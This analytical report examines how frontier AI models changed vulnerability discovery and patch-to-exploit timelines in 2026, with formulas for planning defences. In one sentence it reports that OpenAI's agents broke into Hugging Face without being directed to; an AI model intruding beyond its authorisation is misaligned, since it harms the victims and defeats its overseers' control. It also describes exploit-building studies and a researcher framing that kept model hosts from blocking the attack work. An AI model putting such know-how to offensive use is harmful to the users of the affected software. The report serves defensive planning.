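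People were the bottleneck, because a model can produce reports much faster than people can check them and write the fixes. Anthropic paid security professionals to check the most serious reports before sending them on, to avoid overwhelming maintainers with false alarms. In 89% of 198 reports they reviewed, the professionals agreed exactly with the model's severity rating. If the partners' findings resemble Anthropic's, most of the 10,000 are therefore probably serious.

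Mozilla has published the most detailed account of what happened to the flaws afterwards. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks down the total.

| Source of the bug | Fixes in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
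| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other versions | About 37 |
| Other AI models | About 37 |
| Other methods, such as feeding the browser random input | About 37 |

Mythos Preview accounts for roughly 308 of the 423, or nearly three-quarters. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, but a single one is rarely enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker normally has to combine several.

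Mozilla's software and staff also contributed to this result. Mozilla had spent the previous two months building a system that directs AI models through Mozilla's code, tests their claims and discards the ones that fail. It developed this system with Opus 4.6 and then switched to Mythos Preview. Over 100 people contributed code to the fixes. A small open-source project with access to the same model would have lacked both the system and the staff.

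Mozilla said at the time that it had not found every flaw, and OpenAI's later search with GPT-6 Cyber turned up more. But a design change that Mozilla had made to the browser some years earlier, in response to a series of clever attacks, still blocked that whole class of attack. Mozilla's logs show the models trying that route many times and failing. This protection never relied on attackers lacking skill, so it kept working when a more skilful model arrived.

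### Thirteen firms with access and 267 without

Mozilla's numbers cannot show what would have happened without Mythos Preview. Mosk tries to estimate this for the twelve launch partners and IBM by comparing the change in the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed with the change at Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from all its models. According to a post on X reproduced by Mediafax, the comparison includes 267 Chinese firms.

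Disclosures by the 13 firms rose by about 120% relative to those by the Chinese firms, or 36 more per firm each month on a base of 29. The 13 firms disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws, and vendors took no longer than before to fix the flaws people reported. Epoch AI found a similar surge in serious vulnerabilities among 21 large technology firms.

A weakness of this design is that Anthropic chose the 13 firms, which are among the world's largest software producers, and that Chinese firms disclose flaws under different rules. If China had told its firms to withhold flaws after April, the gap would have widened even if Mythos Preview had no effect. Mosk looked for signs of this and found that Chinese firms instead published more of their own flaws after the launch. But Chinese firms also had weaker AI models, so the 120% includes whatever Western firms could have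 gained from other American models.

The effect shrinks to about 40% in a comparison with 26 large firms outside China, according to the same post. That figure is closer to what Mythos Preview added to the tools already on sale in the West, but it may be too low, because some of the 26 could be among the 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name. Mosk also had to end this comparison in May, before Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations and while the 13 firms' disclosures were still climbing. Those disclosures had nearly doubled in March, when the launch partners already had the model, and passed four times their 2025 average in June.

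Firms without access benefited indirectly, as outside researchers who find software flaws for rewards turned to their products. These researchers could not use Mythos Preview and now had to compete with company teams that could. Those who had previously worked only on the 13 firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products.

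Mosk's most encouraging result is that attackers exploited a smaller share of the 13 firms' flaws. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of them within a month of disclosure, and that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, and spreading the same number over 65 disclosures instead of 29 would by itself lower the share from 1.4% to 0.6%, which accounts for most of the fall. The result therefore shows that publishing many more flaws did not lead to more attacks on them, but not that the firms suffered fewer attacks than before. Also, for any flaw disclosed before late July, the month after disclosure ended before Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights, and few attackers could have had a comparable model by then.

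Mosk counts a flaw as fixed when the vendor releases a patch, whether or not users install it. The launch partners had the longest to prepare, nearly six months if their access began at the start of March. The 150 organisations that joined on 2 June had 87 days before the planned release of the weights. A hospital or small manufacturer outside the programme had no time with the model and could only install patches as others released them.

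## How to estimate how long a security assumption lasts

Glasswing's partners learned only afterwards how long they had before an open-weight model could build similar exploits. Planners need an estimate in advance, and published doubling times and lags are enough to make a rough one. The formulas below are this report's own arithmetic, not an established method.

### The formula

Suppose a defence holds as long as no attacker has an AI model that can complete tasks of a certain length. Four quantities determine how long that lasts:

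- *H* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which the assumption fails;
- *h* is the length of task that the best closed models can complete now, at the same success rate;
- *D* is the time in which that length doubles, in months;
- *L* is the lag of open-weight models, in months.

After *t* months, the best closed models can complete tasks of length *h* · 2^(*t*/*D*). The assumption fails when this reaches *H*, which takes

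*t* = *D* · log₂(*H*/*h*).

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. This is how long the assumption lasts against attackers who can use the best closed models and get past their safeguards. Attackers who depend on open-weight models reach the same point *L* months later, so against them it lasts

*D* · log₂(*H*/*h*) + *L*.

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon on AISI's cyber tasks was 16 minutes. If an attack would take the expert two hours and eight minutes, *H*/*h* is 8, so three doublings are left. The table uses AISI's two estimates of *D*, the four months it found in METR's data, and its lag of 4 to 7 months.

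| Doubling time *D* | Lasts against users of closed models | Lasts against users of open-weight models | Growth in task length over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 months | 28–31 months | 8-fold |
| 4.7 months | 14 months | 18–21 months | 34-fold |
| 4 months | 12 months | 16–19 months | 64-fold |

When AISI revised *D* from 8 months to 4.7, the estimate of how long the assumption should last fell by ten months, even though neither the attack nor the defence had changed.

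If the attack takes an expert half as long as the planner's estimate of *H*, the assumption fails only one doubling earlier, which is four to eight months. An error in *D* affects every remaining doubling. When little margin is left, the lag matters most. At *H*/*h* = 2 and a doubling time of 4.7 months, the lag makes up about half of the total or more.

### What a fixed review date misses

An organisation that reviews its assumptions every two years may have planned for the eightfold growth in the table's top row. If the doubling time is 4.7 months, the tasks that models can complete become 34 times as long in that time. An assumption with an eightfold margin at one review would then fail against closed models ten months before the next.

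The formula also gives the margin an assumption needs at each review. If reviews are *P* months apart, *H*/*h* must be at least 2^(*P*/*D*), or 2^((*P* − *L*)/*D*) if only open-weight models matter. With *D* at 4.7 months and *L* at six, reviews every two years require a 34-fold margin against closed models and a 14-fold margin against open-weight ones. Yearly reviews, which Nguyen proposes for company boards, require margins of about 6 and 2.4. Yearly reviews are therefore reasonable for assumptions with large margins, but not for those close to failing.

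Official assessments appear roughly every year and a half. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025, and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* in November 2026. A doubling time of 4.7 months produces 14-fold growth in the 18 months between the last two.

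### Preparation time

Once a frontier model has a dangerous ability, defenders need to finish their work before an open-weight model has it too. AISI calls the time available for this work "preparation time". It begins when defenders get access to the closed model and ends when the ability becomes available without the same safeguards.

If a defence is in place *R* months after the frontier release, and *R* is greater than *L*, defenders are exposed for *R* − *L* months.

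| Time needed, *R* | If the lag is 4 months | If the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months to spare | 6 months to spare |
| 6 months | Exposed for 2 months | 1 month to spare |
| 12 months | Exposed for 8 months | Exposed for 5 months |
| 24 months | Exposed for 20 months | Exposed for 17 months |

Late access adds to *R*. If a company joined Project Glasswing in June, 87 days before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights, and then needed six months to repair its software, it would be exposed for about three months after the release.

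These figures treat the ability as a single event, but frontier models keep improving. A defender who always waits for the next release before starting work stays (*R* − *L*)/*D* doublings behind attackers. For a defence that takes a year, with a six-month lag and a doubling time of 4.7 months, that is 1.3 doublings. Attackers with open-weight models could then complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as those the defence was built to withstand. This gap would last as long as the trend did.

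### The formula would have missed Mythos Preview

AISI's own test suite can be used to check these values of *D*. Eight hours is 30 times as long as Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, or 4.9 doublings. Counting from Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, models would reach eight hours around the start of 2029 if *D* was 8 months, or around the end of August 2027 if it was 4.7. Mythos Preview completed every task of eight hours or more in the suite in April 2026, before either date.

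Sonnet 4.5 was not the best cyber model of its time, so the starting value was probably too low. Doubling that value moves the second date up to April 2027, which is still a year late. AISI warns that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

On the 4.7-month trend, models should have managed about 40 minutes by April. Instead, one release took them to eight hours, a jump of at least twelvefold, equal to 17 months of ordinary progress. A jump that large uses up an eightfold margin at once, so the 14 months in the earlier example become zero and only the lag remains.

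Meserole (2026) disputes in *The AI Security Landscape* that there was a jump. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, and told Congress in June that the new models continued a long-standing trend. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%. AI systems had also been finding new vulnerabilities for nearly two years. One found a flaw in the SQLite database in summer 2024, researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days with AI in spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep had found about 20 by that August.

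This is good evidence that nobody should have been surprised by better coding or by more discoveries. But Mythos Preview failed 7% of the software tasks, about half the 13% that the forecast implied, so the difference is larger than it looks from the scores. None of Meserole's examples measures exploit-building, where Mythos Preview far surpassed Opus 4.6. The particular skill that a defence depends on can jump while general ability stays on trend.

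The lag is not a guaranteed minimum either. A new training method or better software tools could make a model that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, and the lag for that ability would then be zero. GLM-5.3 is a partial example, since Z.ai made it by training GLM-5.2 further.

### Real targets, reliability and motive

Other errors make the formula too pessimistic. AISI's tests involve no active defenders, so a model that can complete a two-hour benchmark task may fail at a two-hour attack on a company that monitors its network.

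Naam found that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI. If cyber benchmarks overstate horizons by the same factor, an assumption would last five doublings longer than the formula gives, or about two more years at a *D* of 4.7 months. A factor of up to ten may arise because the people METR timed were new to each task. Removing the full factor of ten leaves a factor of 3.3, which would add about eight months. Both figures come from software work, and nobody has measured the factor for attacks on defended networks.

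The choice of success rate matters nearly as much. METR's first estimates of Claude Opus 4.5's horizons at 50% and 80% success differed by a factor of almost 11, or 3.4 doublings, so the same assumption would last 16 months longer on the 80% standard. A criminal who can try a thousand companies needs only occasional success, so even 50% is stricter than necessary. An intruder who gets one chance at a well-guarded system needs much more than 80%. Planners should therefore decide who the attacker is before choosing the rate, then use the same rate for *H* and *h*.

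Some assumptions do not depend on task length. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* gives the example of a software company with 50 employees, which faces little risk of an expert intrusion because experts have more valuable targets, not because its defences are good. That protection disappears when attacks become cheap enough to use on small companies, so the price of a completed attack is a better guide than *H* to how long it will last. Other assumptions rest on what attackers want. NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, even as it makes them faster and more efficient. For example, a longer time horizon does not make a group want to shut down a hospital if it had no wish to before. Attacks that need physical materials or equipment also depend on logistics, which the formula leaves out.

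Together, these errors can move an estimate by more than a year in either direction. The formula is more useful for deciding which assumptions to examine first than for predicting the month in which one will fail.

### Grading the NCSC's 2025 forecast

The NCSC's assessment of 7 May 2025 is a good test of official forecasting because it states most of its judgements in standard probability terms. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means roughly 25–35%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%. The table leaves out the assessment's predictions about the number and speed of attacks.

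| Judgement about the period to 2027 | NCSC's term | Grade, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The most significant development will be AI help with finding and exploiting flaws | Highly likely | Right |
| AI will improve existing techniques rather than create new ones | Highly likely | Right so far, on the NCSC's own data |
| A divide will open between systems that keep pace and those that do not | Almost certain | Right |
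| There will be technical surprises | Likely | Right |
| Only highly capable states will harness AI's full potential in advanced operations | None | Wrong for building exploits |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will be developed | Unlikely | Too low |

The judgement about existing techniques is the hardest for outsiders to check. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), the NCSC had seen no AI use in real attacks that enabled a new class of attack. But the NCSC is assessing its own judgement, and it can count only the AI use it detects. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from an American think tank, lists three new kinds of attack, including instructions that turn a defender's own AI system against it. The 2025 assessment had already described that risk, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as new.

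The claim about states failed when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. The assessment correctly predicted that most other groups would repurpose commercial and open-source models, but it underestimated how good those models would be. It also said better zero-day discovery would depend on skilled attackers who could fine-tune models or build their own. Less than a year later, engineers with no formal security training could use Mythos Preview to build an exploit.

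On automation, the assessment added, without giving a probability, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". Fourteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to. This shows that an intrusion into a real company no longer needs a skilled person at each step, though not that criminals can run such operations at will. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, responded to that summer's incidents by warning that detection after the event would not be enough. The assessment's "unlikely" was defensible, since events with a 30% probability happen fairly often, but its claim that skilled attackers would still be needed should have been qualified.

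The formula would have done no better with the numbers available at the time. AISI's 32-step network attack takes an expert about 20 hours, which is 75 times Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. With the *D* of 8 months that AISI was using in November 2025, the formula predicts that models would reach that length in late 2029. Converting to 50% reliability, using the ratio between METR's two horizons for Opus 4.5, moves the prediction to August 2027. Using the later *D* of 4.7 months as well moves it to November 2026. Mythos Preview was finishing the attack more than half the time by May 2026.

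The NCSC was therefore right about the direction of change, but it underestimated how many attackers would benefit and overestimated how much human skill they would need. Defenders use both judgements as security assumptions. The NCSC's new forecasts are easier to grade because they predict specific events. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* reports one such forecast: AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028.

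### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the lag between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. Nobody can make the lag permanent, but while it lasts, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner's argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns whichever models are best at the time, and these always need enormous computing power. A fixed-capability target concerns one ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, and the cost of reproducing that ability keeps falling. Toner compares controlling a fixed capability to controlling nuclear weapons if they needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot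 of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

A buffer can grow if developers delay the release of widely available models, which increases *L*, or if researchers forecast a capability before it arrives, which lets defenders start early. With *F* months of warning, defenders are exposed for *R* − *L* − *F* months. If a defence takes a year and the lag is six months, they are exposed for six months, and six months' warning would remove that exposure. The 30-day review of new models before release, which CSIS supports and an American executive order of June 2026 called for, would provide one month of warning, and only to people whom the reviewers told.

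Forecasting has a poor record, although it looks like the easier way to gain time. Defenders who relied on either AISI's trend or the NCSC's assessment would have expected Mythos Preview's abilities much later than they came. Toner herself doubts that buffers would be enough if AI advanced very fast and several threats arrived together, or if infrastructure companies could not change their practices in time. Her essay refers to lags of "months or years", and by 2026 the lag was at the short end of that range.

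Governments would struggle to extend a developer's six-month hold on a capability to several years. *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that nonproliferation can gain a few months at most. A longer delay would require control over open-weight releases and perhaps over access to closed models, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo it. The few-months limit applies to current policy, and the delay could grow to years if all the well-funded developers of open-weight models stopped publishing them. But that would require the agreement of companies in China, whose government has its own reasons to support them.

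Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Unlike a buffer, adaptation has no end date. A hospital that can restore its records within a day benefits whether or not the attacker used AI, and still benefits long after the lag has run out.

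Kapoor and Narayanan are optimistic that defenders will adapt, because defenders have done so before. For years, automated tools called fuzzers, which feed programs unusual input until something breaks, have found flaws on a scale that no human could match. Anyone could use them for free, but they became mainly defensive tools. This precedent is encouraging about finding flaws but less so about exploiting them, because after a fuzzer crashes a program, a person still has to do the hard part of the attack.

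The two authors are less optimistic about governments. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they call the American record underwhelming. Britain seems to have a similar problem with spending. In November 2026, the British government announced a £2.4 million fund to help small businesses obtain a basic security certificate. That same month, its own experts called the country's resilience inadequate.

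### Reviews triggered by capability tests

An organisation can also schedule its reviews around changes in what models can do instead of by the calendar. This happened informally in 2026. After Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, New Zealand's NCSC recommended in *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* that organisations review their security.

A planned trigger would come earlier. Work on a replacement defence has to begin when the time left equals the time the work takes, which means when the best closed models reach

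*h* = *H* / 2^((*R* − *L*)/*D*).

If a defence takes a long time to replace, work on the replacement needs to start so early that current models still look harmless. For the attack that requires two hours and eight minutes of expert work, assuming a six-month lag and a doubling time of 4.7 months, a replacement that takes a year should be started when models can complete 53-minute tasks. If the replacement takes two years, the threshold drops to nine minutes, which Sonnet 4.5 had already passed in September 2025.

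Triggers have weaknesses too. On AISI's 4.7-month trend, models were still below the 53-minute threshold in April 2026, and then Mythos Preview passed both the threshold and the full length of the attack in a single release. The organisation would have had only the lag in which to do a year of work. Triggers also depend on somebody running suitable tests and publishing the results promptly, and AISI's narrow suite is now too easy to measure the best models. A trigger therefore works best alongside scheduled reviews, in case the tests miss a change, and extra reviews whenever there is a large jump at the frontier or an open-weight model that matches it is released.

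With continuous monitoring, organisations would not have to choose a date. CSIS wants them to watch constantly for attacks and flaws and make repairs quickly with AI's help, and urges them to strengthen their defences within a few months. It acknowledges that the best results for such systems so far come from controlled tests and pilot projects. Finding flaws in a design also doesn't necessarily lead to changes in it, so the design can still assume that attackers are scarce after years of good monitoring.

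### Defences that do not need scarce attackers

Attacker scarcity is Irregular's term for the assumption that sophisticated attacks need rare experts, so few organisations face them at once. Defences that do not rely on this assumption limit what an attacker gains from getting in. A stolen password should not open the whole network, a failure in one service should not spread to others, and nobody should be able to change a critical component without separate approval. *H* is not meaningful for these measures because they do not become obsolete when models can work for eight hours instead of one, although mistakes in how an organisation sets them up may become easier to find.

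Software design can achieve something similar. The NCSC's annual review argues that finding and patching flaws by hand can't keep up with machines, and calls for technology that prevents whole classes of vulnerability. For example, Mozilla's earlier redesign of Firefox held up against Mythos Preview.

Irregular sells security testing to AI developers and has a commercial interest in the claim that old defences are obsolete, but the NCSC's incident data still support Irregular's recommendations. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of remote services. Many of those attacks didn't require rare expertise, so limiting what an intruder can reach would have helped even before AI made intruders more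 capable.

The main objection is cost. Old industrial equipment often cannot support modern controls, and replacing it takes years. Irregular also concedes that organisations apply such controls inconsistently and let them lapse as their systems change. Irregular suggests using AI to keep the controls in place.

Long projects have the most to gain from this approach. Cyber Shield, the British government's planned system of automated national defence, is a five-year programme, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Parts of it may be ready sooner, but if the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it will grow about 7,000-fold in five years. No forecast of attackers' abilities is reliable across that much growth, so a design that depends on one is likely to be out of date before it is finished.

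## The time between a published fix and a working attack

Most organisations rely on having a few weeks to install a published security fix. They assume that turning the fix into a working exploit takes scarce experts so long that most users will have installed the fix first. In 2026, Anthropic and Epoch AI each tested this assumption, and AI models built working exploits within hours or days.

### Why a fix reveals the flaw

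A security fix changes the part of a program that contained the flaw, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the change is and try to work out what was wrong. An exploit built from that comparison works on any machine that lacks the fix. Security specialists call a publicly known flaw an N-day, as opposed to a zero-day. The patch gap is the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines.

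In open-source software, the time between a fix and an attack can begin before anyone is able to update. A Firefox fix appears in the public source code before Mozilla tests and distributes the change (Thomas, *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*). Mozilla describes such changes as ordinary improvements so that they attract less attention. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 19 days between the public fix and the release for the Firefox flaws it studied. With closed-source software, the gap starts when the company ships the update. Outsiders see only the compiled program, which lacks most of the names and structure that make source code readable, so comparing the old and new versions takes more skill.

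A published fix can also help a weaker model exploit a flaw that a stronger model found. Mozilla has searched Firefox with Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models since February, and has released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025, according to Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*. Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can use the fixes to exploit some of the flaws that stronger models found. GLM-5.3 might never have found those flaws unaided. Open-weight models are months behind at finding flaws, but that lag gives little protection once a fix is public.

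One release can contain many hints for attackers. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports 167 listed flaws in Firefox 159, 108 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. The count is high partly because Mozilla now lists separately many bugs that it used to group together (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026).

### Schedules that rely on slow attackers

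Microsoft releases most of its security fixes once a month, on the second Tuesday, and ships only the most urgent ones sooner. Its Autopatch service then typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices, and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues consider this fairly fast, but many companies are much slower. Companies took a median of 43 days to fix critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 days in 2024, according to Verizon figures cited in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). Companies have reasons to wait, since a faulty patch can crash a system and many patches require downtime.

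Official deadlines have become shorter. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026), the US government's cyber security agency, issued a directive that combines and updates rules from 2019 and 2021. Federal civilian agencies now have three days to fix the highest-risk flaws, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). The deadline depends on whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Lower-risk fixes can wait. In some cases agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before they installed the fix, so CISA evidently expects that three days will sometimes be too slow. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, requires suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

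Secrecy periods also depend on attackers being slow. A researcher who finds a serious flaw usually gives the software's maker up to 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. This practice assumes that probably nobody else has found the flaw, and the security researcher Himanshu Anand argues in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that this assumption no longer holds. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update late, but this helps less if an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix.

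All these schedules made more sense when exploits took weeks. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit. In 2023, a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw appeared after about two weeks. Xiao and colleagues also mention the WannaCry attack of 2017, which came 59 days after Microsoft's fix. But WannaCry reused an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency, so it is a poor measure of how long an exploit takes to build. A month was a reasonable figure for planning, but it was never safe, since nine of Mandiant's 25 flaws were exploited sooner.

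### Anthropic's test on 39 fixes

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave several Claude models 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. For Firefox, the models received the source code changes. For Windows, they had only what an outsider could get on the day of the update, mainly the old and new compiled programs and Microsoft's short advisory. The models had no internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards were off.

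The table gives the results for Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the test.

| | Firefox | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws the model could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Time to trigger the first | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Time to the last exploit | About 12 hours | About 5.7 hours |
| Cost of the exploits | Not stated | $15,700 |

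Triggering a flaw means making the program crash on demand, which shows that the attacker has understood the flaw. An exploit must also take control of the program. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 flaws in Firefox and 15 in Windows, nearly as many as Mythos Preview, but built only two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows. The times are for the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, so an attacker would need to work on all the fixes at once to match them.

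No human helped the models while they worked, but Anthropic's researchers had already chosen the flaws, pointed the models to the right changes and built the software that ran and checked their attempts. They also made the Firefox task easier by testing the JavaScript engine separately from the browser, so a real attacker would still have to get past the browser's other defences. The Windows flaws let an attacker take full control of a machine only if they already have limited access to it. These exploits are therefore important parts of an attack but would not be enough on their own.

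In Xiao and colleagues' Windows tests, eight of the 21 fixes yielded full exploits, at a total cost of $15,700. The researchers overstate these results when they conclude that one person without special expertise can turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. Still, the average of about $2,000 per exploit is remarkably low. A lone professional on RAND's scale, with $10,000 to spend, could afford five. In the Firefox tests, each attempt was limited to three million tokens, and an attacker who used more might have succeeded more often.

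The study also casts doubt on the common practice of using exploitability ratings to decide which fixes can wait. Microsoft had rated exploitation of 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and fully exploited one rated "unlikely". Microsoft bases these ratings on what human researchers can do. CISA's rules have a similar weakness because they consider whether attackers can automate an exploit, which depends on the models available to them.

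### Epoch's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox and Chrome

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, could do the same work as Mythos Preview.

Epoch gave GLM-5.3 each Firefox version, simple tools and all the information public on the day that version was released. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release and gave it no further help. It had to recognise which of the many ordinary-looking changes were security fixes, which Anthropic's test had not required. The goal was a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

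GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The fastest success took about 12 hours of the 48 allowed, and each version cost about $1,000 to attack. The researchers described the work as a security exercise, as a real attacker could, and neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked it.

The $1,000 does not include preparation. Epoch spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, including earlier tests and building a realistic offline environment. An amateur with $1,000 and several days could just about carry out one attack, but only with working tools that somebody else had built. A criminal group could pay for its own tools once and reuse them on every release.

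The six successes are also not independent. Attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, and GLM-5.3 found the same one in every attempt. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. KIberblick reports that the researchers expect the fix to make such attacks substantially harder, but do not know whether the attacks would still work.

Epoch spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, and they failed. The result therefore doesn't automatically carry over to every browser, but the failure is weak evidence that Chrome is safe. Ament and colleagues think better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Kumari reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 had already combined two known Chrome flaws into an exploit for $20.40, although people had chosen the flaws for it.

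### How long users are exposed

Suppose a user gets the fix *G* days after it becomes public, and an attacker needs *E* days to build an exploit from it. The user is then exposed for *G* − *E* days, or not at all if *E* is larger.

| Time until the user has the fix, *G* | Exploit takes 30 days | Exploit takes 2 days | Exploit takes 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days (CISA's shortest deadline) | None | 1 day | 2.8 days |
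| 11 days (forced restart under Autopatch) | None | 9 days | 10.8 days |
| 19 days (median Firefox fix in Anthropic's test) | None | 17 days | 18.8 days |
| 43 days (median company, critical flaws) | 13 days | 41 days | 42.8 days |
| 90 days (a device serviced once a quarter) | 60 days | 88 days | 89.8 days |

The Firefox row assumes that the user updates on the day of release. The biggest change is for organisations that install fixes within two or three weeks, because they no longer finish before most exploits are ready. Cutting *E* further, from two days to six hours, makes little difference except to those who update within a few days.

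Weekly releases shorten the exposure but do not remove it. Epoch's six Firefox versions covered 40 days, an average of 6.7 days each. An attacker who started on release day and used the full 48 hours would have had a working exploit for the remaining 4.7 days until the next release, even against users who installed every update immediately.

Exposed systems are not always attacked, because an attacker still has to get victims to visit a malicious page, or find and reach vulnerable machines, and then avoid detection. In July 2026, Mozilla said that exploit code for two Firefox flaws was public but that it knew of no attacks using them, according to The Hacker News' *Firefox, Chrome, Adobe, and VMware Updates Fix Multiple Critical Security Flaws* (2026). But attackers use some flaws very quickly. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, mentions one that was exploited within 20 hours of disclosure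 and another within 10 hours.

### Shorter gaps and hidden fixes

The most direct remedy is to release fixes sooner. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, and Mozilla has halved the time between major Firefox versions. But a browser still needs several days of testing, and some users postpone the restart that completes an update. Frequent releases also take staff time, which large companies can spare more easily than volunteer projects.

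Developers could instead keep a fix out of the public code until the release is ready, as Ament and colleagues recommend. In an open-source project, fewer people could then review and test the change, and public review is one of the main benefits of working in the open. Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a maintainer of the programming language OCaml whose AI agents could find an unpublished flaw from a rough idea of what it was about. Even if the fix stays secret until the release, attackers can then compare the old and new versions, as the Windows results show.

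Mozilla again withholds only one part of the information, the tests that check whether an old bug has returned, because they can reveal how to trigger it. This has few drawbacks, but it probably doesn't protect users much on its own. Anthropic had removed those tests from the Firefox fixes it gave its models, and Mythos Preview still built eight exploits.

On 29 October, Mozilla announced a more ambitious plan to stagger its fixes. To take over Firefox, an attacker usually needs at least two flaws, one to run code in the process that displays a page and another to escape the sandbox that confines that process. Mozilla wants to schedule fixes so that the gaps for the two layers overlap less and a published fix reveals only half of what an attacker needs. The plan has no start date, and Bobby Holley, the Mozilla engineer who described it, says it will require coordinating several development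 processes. Staggering would not have stopped Epoch's attacks on the most recent versions, because GLM-5.3 found the second flaw without a fix to guide it. It works only if defenders have already removed the flaws that such a model can find without that help.

### Faster installation and fewer flaws

Automatic updates shorten the part of the gap that depends on users. Microsoft can already install some fixes without a restart. But a faulty update would reach more machines before anyone noticed, which is why companies test updates first. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025) suggest that organisations might create their own patches without waiting for the vendor. That would help with neglected software, but the patch might be incorrect or incompatible with later updates, and it is unclear who would be liable if it failed.

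Another approach is to have fewer flaws to fix. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors, and adding protections that block whole classes of exploit. This is slow and expensive. Mozilla has adopted Rust but can't put other work on hold to rewrite decades of older code, and Rust prevents only some kinds of flaw.

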